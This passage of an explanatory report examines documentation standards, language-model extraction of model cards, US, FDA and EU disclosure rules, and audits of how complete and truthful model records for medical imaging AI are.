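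HL7 then gave up on describing the model in fields. In the version put to a vote in January 2026, HL7's *StructureDefinition AI ModelCard* defines the card as an attached document, either plain text with simple formatting or a file in CHAI's format. The fields around it give the document's type, category and status. The HL7 column in the table is therefore empty, although the attached card may cover every row. The advantage is that hospitals can exchange cards without first agreeing on their contents. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a log of later changes, records the answer "indifferent" to a question about which kind of card HL7 preferred.

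The rules have two weak points. They require an attachment but make both the embedded file and the link to it optional, so a record with neither could apparently pass. They also require every model card to have the category "AI Input Prompt", which is meant for instructions typed into a language model. HL7's example record for Aidoc's card includes this category, so a search for prompts would return that card. The rules would therefore reject correctly labelled cards and accept mislabelled ones. The category is probably left over from before HL7 gave prompts a separate set of rules. HL7 has since revised how it represents cards and prompts, so the mistake may be gone.

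The vote had closed by 31 January 2026, when CHAI (2026) reported that the team was revising the guide. HL7 now labels its working copy "1.0.0 - release" but describes it on the same page as "not an authorized publication".

### The proposed IHE profile

A hospital that wants to compare models before buying one needs a way to collect the models' records. Takahashi and Daye (2025) proposed one, the *Radiology AI Metada Index (RAIMI)*, to IHE, which writes instructions, called profiles, for using existing health standards together. In their first example, a hospital compares two commercial products that detect bleeding in the brain. One vendor advertises a high AUROC without describing the patients or scanners in the test set, while the other describes its data but uses different metrics. Someone has to read all the documents and may still be unable to compare the products.

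Under the proposal, each vendor would send its model card to a central repository as a JSON file based on ROADMAP. The hospital's software would query the repository, download the matching cards and display them side by side. The messages would be nearly the same as those in an existing IHE profile for sharing medical documents, so vendors that already support that profile would have little new to build. The proposal would cover model cards first and dataset records second.

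Takahashi and Daye list acquisition parameters, which would include slice thickness, only among the dataset fields. A model card would cover inputs and outputs more generally. This arrangement suits a researcher looking for chest CTs with particular settings, which is their second example, better than a hospital that wants to know whether a model accepts its scans.

They say the main risk is that vendors and researchers won't produce the files if doing so takes too much work. They also leave open who would maintain the standard and how anyone would verify the claims in a card. A repository makes a reported sensitivity easier to find and compare, even if the figure is false.

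The sixth version of RAIMI, dated 25 August 2025, was still a proposal, so IHE had no finished profile for vendors to implement or hospitals to use.

### Extracting records from papers

Developers have little reason to fill in a long form for a model they published years ago. A language model can draft the record from the paper instead, and two projects have tried this on a large scale.

In *Automated extraction of artificial intelligence model and dataset characteristics from papers*, Suri, Gonzales and colleagues had three language models fill in 76 fields about the AI model and 78 about the dataset for each of ten papers. Experts gave each answer three points if it was accurate and complete, two if it was accurate but incomplete, and one if any of it was wrong. GPT-5 scored 4,528 out of a possible 4,620 points (10 papers × 154 fields × 3 points).

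That looks like 98%, but a language model that got everything wrong would still have scored 1,540 points, or 33%. Subtracting those points gives a fairer figure:

(4,528 − 1,540) / (4,620 − 1,540) = 2,988 / 3,080 ≈ 97%.

| Language model | Points | Share of maximum | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4,528 | 98% | 97% |
| Claude | 4,438 | 96% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,410 | 95% | 93% |

GPT-5 lost 92 points, which means it gave between 46 faulty answers, if all were wrong, and 92, if all were incomplete. That is about five to nine faults in each paper's 154-field record. The results aren't broken down by field, which matters because a wrong threshold is much worse than a misspelt affiliation.

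The table lists only "Claude" because the paper gives the version as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the methods and Claude 4.1 Opus in the results. Software extracting a record from this paper would have to pick one, and the record would not show the discrepancy.

The team then ran GPT-5 on 311 papers and competition descriptions, at about $0.21 each, or $65 in total. This produced 283 model cards and 282 dataset cards. The team says all of them are available through ATLAS, but ATLAS had only a little over 230 cards in March 2026, so most of the drafts had probably not been published by then. The extraction also showed that papers seldom describe their patients' demographics or how people labelled the images, so a language model often can't fill in those fields from the paper.

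*Automated, efficient extraction of structured metadata for radiology AI models and datasets* (Suri, Reddy and colleagues) reports an earlier test of GPT-4o on 54 papers and 40 fields. Of the model's answers, 81.5% were right, 15.5% were incomplete and 3% were wrong. Counting an incomplete answer as half right, as the 97% score does, gives about 89%. The two tests used different papers and fields, so their scores give only a rough idea of the progress. Newer language models would probably do better still.

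### OpenRad

Vrettos, Papadaki and colleagues (2026) describe the larger project in *OpenRad*. They searched three databases and found 5,239 records of papers. After removing duplicates, papers on other subjects and papers without public code or a public model, they had 1,694. Only 27 of those models already had an ATLAS card.

An open language model, gpt-oss:120b, drafted the records on the team's own computers, following the ATLAS schema. It used the full paper where possible and otherwise only the abstract, which seldom includes details such as slice thickness. Vrettos and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that limited computing power kept them from filling in every field.

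Ten AI researchers, an assistant professor and nine doctoral or master's students, then checked every record. Of their corrections, 78.5% were minor, such as typos or incomplete metrics, and the rest were major, such as missing fields or broken links. The team doesn't report the total number of corrections, so this percentage doesn't show how often the drafts were wrong.

To see how stable the drafts were, the team ran 225 papers through the language model again and compared the text of each field with the first run. One measure counts the letters that someone would have to change to turn one text into the other. Another divides the number of words the two texts share by the number of different words in both. The typical (median) agreement was:

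| Field | By letters | By words |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 100% | 100% |
| Authors | 100% | 100% |
| Link to the code | 100% | 100% |
| Architecture | 74% | 62% |
| Limitations | 41% | 30% |

The preprint gives averages instead, and for limitations these are 46% to 50%. On either version, agreement on limitations was half at best.

Vrettos and colleagues attribute the low scores to rephrasing, and their reviewers found that the meaning usually stayed the same. Rephrasing is surely part of the cause, since "data from one hospital" and "single-centre study" describe the same weakness without sharing any words. But it can't easily explain the spread in scores. For at least a quarter of the papers, agreement on limitations was 0% even when measured by letters, and two English sentences almost always share some letters. Most likely, one run listed limitations and the other left the field blank.

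A hospital reading a blank limitations field would then be unable to tell whether the paper mentioned no limitations or the software missed them. One remedy is to run the extraction several times and have a reviewer check every field on which the runs disagree. Fields on which they agree still need some checking, because a language model can repeat a mistake across runs.

### An ATLAS model card without a model

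One card in ATLAS has the correct form, but the paper it is based on offers no model for anyone to use. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, studied how much experts disagree when they label chest X-rays, and how the lists of findings differ between two public datasets and a commercial product. They recommend tying such lists to an ontology.

ATLAS nevertheless lists the study as a model, with these entries:

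| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0 |
| Clinical benefit | "Not a deployable model", followed by a description of the study |
| Input | Eight people's labels for 500 X-rays |
| Output | Measures of agreement between the labels |
| Licence | The copyright notice of the journal article |
| SNOMED codes | Pneumothorax and pneumonia |

The card specifies its schema and has a DOI and a working link to the article. A search by code for pneumonia models could return it alongside cards for real models. The clinical benefit entry is honest, but the schema checks only that the field contains text.

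The card may have started as an automatic draft. Its funding entry begins "Acknowledgments note support for", which sounds more like a summary of the paper than something its authors would write about themselves. A language model asked to fill in a model card will tend to produce one even if the paper contains no model.

Another card, RSNA's *Code-free deep learning platforms for chest radiograph analysis*, has a similar problem. The models existed only inside the commercial platforms that the study tested, and according to the availability field, there is no separate model to download.

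A required yes-or-no field called `model_available` would catch both cases. JSON Schema can make one field depend on another, so a "yes" could make the link to the weights compulsory. A "no" could exclude the card from searches for usable models. OpenRad already does something similar by checking each code repository for trained weights or a working demo.

Other text fields would benefit from stricter types. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* is a card for a model that clears some mammograms without a radiologist. Its decision threshold field contains the sensitivity the developers chose the threshold to reach (99%, or alternatively 97%), but not the threshold itself. If the schema required a number there, the card would fail validation until someone supplied the threshold.

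## What regulators require a record to say

Developers can choose whether to use a schema. Regulators can compel a company to supply information, but only for certain kinds of software, and a hospital may run imaging tools that fall under several sets of rules or none.

### The software HTI-1 covered

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), usually called HTI-1, required vendors whose certified software came with predictive tools to supply 31 "source attributes" for each tool, such as its intended use and known risks. ONC calls these the "AI model card" requirements, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes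 Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Analysis* (2023), from a health technology association, explains that the definition of a predictive tool covered any technology that learns relationships from example data and uses them to support decisions, regardless of risk. It included both a simple regression that predicts missed appointments and a large language model. ONC excluded simulations whose parameters a person had chosen, because they learn nothing from data.

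A network that outlines spleens has learned from examples, so it could easily meet this definition. Whether HTI-1 applied to it depended on who supplied it and how. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) points out that the algorithm requirements apply only to certified health IT, as opposed to healthcare software in general. For the spleen model, there are three likely cases:

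- A health record vendor includes the model in a product certified for decision support. The vendor must supply the attributes.
- An imaging company sells the model separately, and it sends spleen volumes to the health record. HTI-1 doesn't apply to the imaging company.
- The radiology department downloads the model and runs it on its own computers. Again, nobody has to supply anything.

Most stand-alone imaging software fell outside ONC's rule. HIMSS describes the rule's duty as limited to tools that the certified developer created, but ONC's *Decision support* also includes tools made by another party if the developer supplies them as part of its certified product. ONC's reading is the safer one because ONC wrote the rule.

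### The 31 source attributes

HTI-1 sorts the attributes into nine groups:

| Group | Number | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Name and contact; funding; the value the tool produces; whether this is a prediction, a classification or something else |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use; patients; users; whether the tool informs, augments or replaces clinical decisions |
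| Cautioned out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, situations and patients to avoid; known risks, unsuitable settings and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Rules for including patients in the training data; personal characteristics used as inputs; how representative the data are; their relevance to the intended setting |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair; how it managed bias |
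| External validation | 4 | Source of the outside data; who ran the test; how representative the data are; how the test worked |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on test data from the training source; the same two on outside data; studies of patient outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors validity and fairness over time; results for both on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects problems |

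Much of this resembles the CHAI card, so a vendor that had filled one in thoroughly would already have had many of the answers.

The list suits a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's record much better than one that reads scans. The only inputs it names are the patient's race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and health status. A developer had to disclose whether a model used the patient's language, but no attribute requires the modality, slice thickness or contrast of a scan. Aidoc could have given its slice thickness range of 0.625 to 5.0 mm under known limitations, but a developer who left out such a range could still have filled in every attribute.

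HTI-1's list for predictive tools has no attribute for the licence either or, more surprisingly, for the tool's version or release date. Its separate list of 13 attributes for alerts based on clinical guidelines does include release and revision dates. A hospital could therefore learn when its vendor last revised a drug-dosing reminder without necessarily being able to learn when the vendor last retrained a neural network.

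A record could omit some information. HIMSS lists external validation, results on outside and local data, and studies of outcomes as required only "when available". Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* adds that the software had to tell users when certain attributes were unavailable, and that the developer had to supply the information if it was later produced. A developer could therefore meet the rule without ever testing its model at another hospital, provided it disclosed the gap.

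### Who could see the attributes

The descriptions had to be in plain language. HIMSS says end users could reach them on the screen itself, by clicking through for more detail, or through a link to another page. According to Mondaq, the software also had to let "a limited set of identified users" record, change and view the attributes. A hospital could give these rights to the committee that approves its AI tools. That committee could also enter attributes for a model the department had downloaded, so HTI-1 helped a little even with software it didn't cover.

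HTI-1 did not make the attributes public. They were for users of the software, so a hospital comparing two products before buying one had no right under the rule to see them. The hospital could see a summary of how each developer managed risk, which HTI-1 required developers to publish.

The risk-management duty was separate from the attributes. Developers had to analyse each predictive tool for validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, reduce the risks they found, and have rules for managing data. HIMSS notes that developers had to review the public summary every year and make it available through a link, without preconditions such as a login.

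ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023) gives 1 January 2025 as the date the new decision-support requirements replaced the old ones. From then on, developers also had to keep the attributes and risk information up to date.

### What HTI-5 removes

ONC released a second rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It removes the attributes for predictive tools and the risk-management duty less than two years after they began.

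The December 2025 proposal had gone further than the final rule in other areas. ONC wanted to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final version removes 14 and revises seven. ONC kept many requirements it had planned to drop, including those on privacy and security, but it still dropped the model card requirement. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, one of its reasons was that clinicians rarely opened model cards during care, although some commenters had argued that the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams.

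Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists three deletions:

- the source attributes and the functions for viewing and changing them;
- the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools;
- the continuing duty to review and update both sets of information.

The $1.55 billion in the title is ONC's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

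ONC published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of HTI-5, on 28 October. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, except for three numbered instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Sixty days after publication is Sunday 27 December, but GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, gives the effective date as Monday 28 December 2026.

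The model card requirement almost certainly ends on 28 December rather than 1 January. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the decision-support changes among those that would take effect with the rule itself, and reserves 1 January for items such as family health history. Nonalgorithmic also gives 28 December for both the attributes and the risk-management duty. Until then, vendors still have to supply the attributes.

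ONC revised the decision-support criterion instead of removing it, so some duties remain. If Pennic's list is complete, these parts of the 2024 text survive:

- Alerts and other interventions must appear while someone is using the software.
- Authorised staff must be able to choose which interventions are active, including predictive ones, and configure them by the user's role.
- The software must be able to offer guideline-based interventions that draw on data such as diagnoses, medications, allergies and laboratory results.
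- Users must be able to give feedback on those interventions, and authorised staff must be able to export it.

A hospital can therefore still switch a predictive tool on or off, but the vendor no longer has to describe the data the tool was trained on. Pennic's summary doesn't make clear whether the 13 attributes for guideline-based alerts are also removed. It lists the whole source-attribute paragraph as deleted, which would include them, but describes only the attributes for predictive tools.

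HTI-5 doesn't prevent anyone from supplying the information. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small clinic has much less bargaining power. For imaging, the contract should also cover the fields that HTI-1 left out, starting with the scans the developer used to test the model.

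### FDA labelling and public summaries

HTI-5 matters less for imaging products than for most predictive tools because the FDA also regulates imaging products. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. A company that sells a model for diagnosing or triaging patients from CT scans therefore has to meet the FDA's requirements for medical devices.

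The most specific duties depend on the type of product. For software that triages scans, such as Aidoc's bleeding detector, a federal regulation (21 CFR 892.2080) lists what the labelling must include:

- the patients for whom the device is indicated;
- the intended users and the training they need;
- warnings and limitations, including situations in which the device may fail;
- compatible imaging hardware, imaging protocols and requirements for input images;
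- operating instructions;
- a detailed summary of performance tests, with measures of uncertainty and results by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

The fourth item is the closest that US rules come to requiring fields for slice thickness and contrast. It doesn't name either, but both are part of an imaging protocol, and a triage product that fails on 5 mm slices should disclose this under "requirements for input images". The item probably also explains why Aidoc's card is precise about scanners and slices but gives little detail on risk.

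Software that only measures a spleen would normally come under a different regulation, for image processing (21 CFR 892.2050), which has no such list. The general labelling rules for devices still apply, on matters such as purpose, directions and warnings. Two products that read the same CT scan can therefore have quite different documentation requirements.

The public can also read summaries of cleared devices. Most imaging AI reaches the US market by a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The usual 510(k) summary describes the device, its intended use, how it compares with the earlier product and the tests behind that comparison. The FDA publishes it after clearance. This makes it available to hospitals before they buy, unlike the HTI-1 attributes, but the rules for these summaries predate modern AI and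 don't ask for training data. (How complete the summaries are is a matter for the next section.)

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices would fill much of that gap. For the labelling, the FDA recommends a plain account of what the AI does, its inputs and outputs, the degree of automation, the data behind its development and testing, its performance and its known limitations. For the public summary, it recommends:

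- a statement that the device uses AI, and how;
- the type of model, such as a convolutional neural network;
- the size, sources and demographics of the development and test data;
- how confident users can be in the results;
- how the manufacturer will update and maintain the model.

The draft includes an example model card that puts this information in one short document. A hospital could compare two such cards without searching through two user manuals. The FDA offers the card as one possible format, so a manufacturer may put the same information elsewhere in its labelling.

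The FDA's draft guidance isn't binding, and a final version wouldn't be either, though reviewers would expect companies to follow the final version or explain their alternative. Anyone preparing a submission should check whether it has been published, because the recommendations may have changed.

### European Union rules

In the EU, a medical imaging product can fall under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021, though many older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their risk class. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes any AI medical device that an independent body must assess. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment. Aidoc's bleeding detector, for example, is in class IIa, the lowest class in which software normally needs it.

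Under the MDR, the instructions for use must give the intended purpose, indications, contraindications, patients, users, expected clinical benefits, performance and remaining risks. For a measuring device, they must also give the claimed accuracy. For a spleen model, that means the likely error in millilitres as well as a Dice score. The manufacturer must also describe the hardware and network its software needs. The MDR doesn't specifically require information about training data, since legislators wrote it for medical devices of every kind.

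The AI Act asks for more about the model. Article 13 covers the instructions that go to the hospital, and several of its items apply only "when appropriate":

- the intended purpose, and the level of accuracy the developer tested;
- foreseeable circumstances that could lead to risks;
- performance for particular groups of people;
- specifications for the input data, and relevant information about the training and test data;
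- how to interpret the output, and how people should oversee it;
- planned changes, maintenance and the computing power the system needs.

Slice thickness and contrast belong under "specifications for the input data." A manufacturer could hardly argue that including them is inappropriate for a lung nodule detector that misses more nodules on thick slices.

The technical documentation covers more, but the manufacturer keeps it for regulators and the body that assesses the device, so hospitals don't normally see it. Annex IV of the Act requires the version and its relation to earlier versions, the design of the model, any pre-trained systems it builds on, and the test results. It also requires "datasheets" that describe where the training data came from and how people selected and labelled them. Gebru and colleagues used the same term, but their datasheets were meant for anyone who might use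 the data. A manufacturer covered by both laws can keep a single set of documentation.

The application date is less settled. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. It is worth checking the amended text before relying on the 2027 date. The MDR's duties apply in the meantime.

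### Fields by authority

The table covers only information that has to reach users, so it leaves out the EU's technical documentation. "Yes" means the text names the item, and "if relevant" means the text names it with a qualification. The FDA draft column shows only recommendations.

| Field | HTI-1 (ends 28 December 2026) | FDA triage rule | FDA draft | EU AI Act | EU MDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
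| Intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patients and users | Yes | Yes | Yes | If relevant | Yes |
| Limitations and risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Yes | No | Yes | If relevant | No |
| Performance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results by subgroup | As "fairness" | Yes | Yes | If relevant | No |
| Requirements for the scan | No | Yes | Yes | If relevant | Only in general terms |
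| Slice thickness and contrast | No | Within imaging protocols | Within inputs | Within input data | Only in general terms |
| Funding | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Licence | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the four binding texts names slice thickness or contrast. Regulators write for many kinds of product, so they ask for "imaging protocols" or "input data" and leave the manufacturer to decide what that includes. This is reasonable for a law, but it can make two compliant records very hard to compare. One manufacturer might write "non-contrast CT, 0.625 to 5.0 mm" and another "standard abdominal CT".

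Medical device regulators omit the licence for a different reason. They care whether a product is safe and does what its manufacturer promises, and the buyer gets the terms of use in the contract. Someone who downloads free weights has no purchase contract, only whatever licence the developer attached.

### Research models outside the rules

Most of these duties don't apply to a model such as TotalSegmentator, which its developers offer for research and not for clinical use. HTI-1 covered it only if a vendor built it into certified software. The FDA and the MDR regulate products offered for a medical purpose, and the AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

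A model marked "for research use only" can still be a medical device, because under the MDR a product's intended purpose also depends on its instructions and promotional material. For example, a developer who adds that disclaimer to a page headed "Detect spleen disease in seconds" could still be offering a medical device.

EU law may also treat the hospital as the manufacturer if its radiology department builds the free model into its own tool and uses the volumes to treat patients. Hospitals can use an exemption for devices they make and use themselves, but they must meet conditions that include documenting the design and performance. The hospital would then need details about training data and testing that only the original developers have and that it would have no legal right to demand.

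The law requires very little of a research developer beyond respecting the licences of other people's code and data. Users still need much the same information as paying customers, and arguably more, because no regulator has reviewed the model and there may be no support desk. At a minimum, the developer should state the model's regulatory status, describe the scans used for training and testing, and list what nobody has tested. This needn't take long. TotalSegmentator's developers could have answered the forum question about contrast agents with one line listing the contrast phases in their training data.

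## Whether records are completed, read and acted on

The law asks so little of research developers that most model records exist only because someone chose to write one. It is hard to establish whether hospitals gain anything from that effort, partly because "people use model records" can mean five different things. For the department measuring spleens, they look like this:

| Question | In the spleen project | How to find out |
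|---|---|---|
| Does a record exist? | The download includes a model card | Count the files |
| Is it complete? | The card gives slice thickness, contrast phases and limitations | Compare it with a list of fields |
| Is it true? | The model really reaches the stated Dice score | Repeat the test |
| Does anyone read it? | A radiologist, a committee or a program opens it | Check access logs, or ask |
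| Does it change a decision? | The department leaves out its 5 mm scans because of it | Compare hospitals with and without the record |

Researchers can most easily study whether records exist and are complete, because software can count files and sections for thousands of models with little effort. It is much harder to study whether people read the records and use them to make decisions, which is what the US government and its critics argued about in 2026.

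### Model cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. About 43% had a card (the paper's text gives 44.2%, but its counts come to 42.8%). Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, but the cards didn't necessarily attract users, since developers of popular models have more reason to write them.

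The team then searched the 32,111 cards for keywords that mark each section. For example, a card that mentioned CO2 counted as having a section on environmental impact.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had built the model but not how well it worked. Cards for popular models were longer, averaging 521 words compared with 191 across all cards, but more than half still had no evaluation section. The share of cards with a training section was rising by 0.2 percentage points a week, while most other sections were becoming rarer.

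The section on environmental impact was rare but becoming more common because the software that trained the model often wrote it. In 542 of 639 cases, that software had copied the text word for word from a template. Imaging developers could do the same for voxel spacing, intensity window and patch size, since training software already has these values and could enter them in the record automatically.

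A section can also exist and contain very little. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in four of the sections by topic. In the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not a clinical diagnostic tool, while about half discussed limits of the training data. Of the evaluation sections on all cards, 26.9% contained sentences about results. Since only 15.4% of cards had such a section, that comes to

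0.154 × 0.269 ≈ 0.04,

or about 4% of cards, roughly 1,300 of the 32,111. The true share is probably higher, because a method that sorts sentences can easily miss results in a table.

More models have cards now, but the contents seem to have improved less. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* put the share of models with cards at 67% in 2025. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, which covers about 98,000 Hugging Face models, found a training dataset for 39% of them, training settings for 25% and technical limitations for 16.7%. The last figure is almost the same as the 17.4% from 2022, although the two teams chose and searched their models differently.

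The 2026 count also recorded no entries for intended use or performance metrics in any of the 98,000 models. This is almost certainly a fault in the extraction software, because Liang and colleagues had found thousands of cards with evaluation sections, and many that described the model's purpose. An auditor who gets a zero should test the software on a few cards that clearly contain the field before accepting the result.

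*AI Transparency Atlas* graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 categories, marking each category as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards had something on evaluation metrics, compared with 15% in the 2022 study. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of cards, and part from counting any mention instead of looking for a section. About 60% of the cards covered out-of-scope uses. Cards commonly mentioned limitations but rarely described them in detail.

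The same project has a scoring scheme in which three language models vote on how completely a developer has documented each item. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. But the weights are designed for chatbots. Items such as chemical weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and flattery of the user add up to 33 of the 100 points, while the model's inputs are worth two. If the spleen model's developer documented everything relevant and left those items blank, the record would score at most 67%. Completeness percentages are comparable only if they use the same fields and weights.

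*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) compares the text of Hugging Face cards with the templates in a draft documentation standard from September 2025, rather than using a hand-made checklist. It then relates this similarity to how reusable the models are. Text similarity is quick to compute for any number of cards, but a developer could score well by repeating the template's vocabulary without supplying the facts.

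These counts cover mostly language models, but imaging models are no better documented. Fewer than half of the imaging models that the MHub.ai team packaged had complete documentation, and very few of the models in OpenRad had an ATLAS card.

### Public documents for cleared devices

Researchers have also reviewed the public summaries that a regulator requires companies to write for medical devices. For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, three investigators wrote a codebook and six people used it to extract data from the FDA's summaries. They recorded the study design, whether the data were retrospective or prospective, and what each summary covered on safety and bias. They also separated statistical measures, such as sensitivity, from clinical ones, such as survival, time to treatment and cost. A hospital needs both, because a model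 can find more bleeds without any patient getting treatment sooner.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* included every AI device on the FDA's public list up to 31 August 2024. The benefit-risk review used data from July 2023 to January 2024. Both therefore describe practice before the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, which recommends adding much of the missing information to the summaries.

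In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) draw on the earlier audits to list three familiar gaps in the summaries: patient demographics, details of how the company developed the model, and clinical validation data. They also propose a hypothesis, which still needs testing, that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give an outsider few ways to judge whether the device is fair. For instance, a long summary might describe software tests and compare the product with an older one, yet contain no results by age.

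Evidence on patient outcomes is the scarcest of all. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 0.2% of the devices on the market by 5 December 2025 had been tested this way. The team found published studies through automated searches of PubMed, a database of medical papers, and registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so it could have missed a trial that the company never linked. Even ten times as many tested devices would be only about 2% of the total.

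For imaging, the most useful checklist comes from Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* gave each approved product a 1 or a 0 for every item, depending on whether its public documents contained the information:

- total number of cases;
- age, sex, and nationality, ethnicity or race (all three for "complete" demographics);
- information on vendors and on sites;
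- performance broken down by any demographic or technical variable.

The team sensibly didn't add the items up into a score, because nobody knows how to weigh a scanner list against an age range. But scoring by presence can also miss important gaps. Suppose a company reports 1,200 scans of Japanese patients aged 20 to 90, 55% of them men, from three named hospitals and two scanner makers, with separate results for men and women. It would get full marks, but the checklist has no item for slice thickness or contrast, so a hospital with 5 mm scans would still not know whether to use the product.

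Outside reviewers have less information to examine in Europe, because the technical documentation for CE-marked products (those that carry the EU's mark of conformity) isn't public. For most imaging software, they can see only what the company publishes, so a blank field may mean that the information is private or that it doesn't exist.

### Whether the entries are true

A completeness audit can't detect a false entry. MONAI's worked example, which gives the modality of a CT model as "MR", would count as filled in. Aidoc's "None" under known biases would also count, as would the thousands of licence labels that have no accompanying licence text.

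Those are probably honest mistakes, but companies also have a reason to exaggerate. In a letter to federal health officials, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer over what the letter describes as false claims to hospitals and doctors. Liang and colleagues note that model cards, unlike scientific papers, are not peer reviewed. A radiologist does review each ATLAS card, but a reviewer who has only the paper can't tell whether its numbers are right.

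Hospitals seldom seem to fill that gap. In August 2022, California's attorney general began an inquiry into how hospitals address racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. According to the letter, many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the vendor had built it and said that important information was proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced or worsened bias. The letter doesn't give the number of hospitals that answered, so these findings are better read as common problems than as survey results.

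An accurate record can also mislead. The predictive value from Lunit's clearance study was correct for that study but far too high for Emory, where cancer was much rarer.

For a segmentation model, checking a claim is fairly cheap. Suppose that a record gives a Dice score of 0.95 for the spleen, and that a radiologist outlines the spleen on 30 local scans. If the scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% interval for the local average is about

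±1.96 × 0.05 / √30 ≈ ±0.02.

A local average of 0.90 would then be clearly worse than the record's 0.95. The test wouldn't show whether the developer exaggerated or the hospital's scans are harder, but either way the department could stop relying on the record's figure.

### ONC's evidence on readers

The argument over whether anyone reads model records came to a head with HTI-5, the US rule that ends the source attribute requirement on 28 December 2026. ONC, the health IT office, set out its case in the December 2025 proposal, printed in the Federal Register. Four of its points concern use and benefit:

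- Software vendors had reported that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to engage with source attributes during care.
- ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one.
- It also had no public evidence that the attributes had helped patients, for example by leading a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data.
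- In 2024 it had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals choosing better sepsis models, and it saw no sign of them.

ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals and clinicians would find the attributes valuable when choosing a tool. It also made two arguments that don't depend on whether clinicians read the attributes. It said the requirement was unfair to certified vendors, because other healthcare technology companies faced nothing similar, and that it held back innovation.

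The first point rests on an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents companies that sell health record software. Its members had to build and maintain the displays, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they were also well placed to know how often anyone opened the displays. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but did not mention model cards.

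Vendors can supply figures on how much a feature is used when they collect them. Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC cites test results showing that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications using a feature that merges medication lists from different providers. ONC cites no comparable count for source attributes.

ONC treated the medication feature's heavy use as a reason to drop the requirement for it, reasoning that vendors would keep such a popular feature anyway. It proposed dropping the requirements for security tags partly because few products were certified for them, and it gave low use as a reason to drop source attributes too. Each argument is reasonable on its own, but if both high and low use can justify dropping a requirement, its value needs to be judged by something other than use.

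### The comments for and against

The California letter, dated 27 February 2026, answers ONC point by point. Its main evidence that providers want this information is the hospital inquiry, in which they told the attorney general's office that they needed understandable and comprehensive information from vendors. The letter also cites a March 2025 CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. It reports that CHAI had introduced its model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente.

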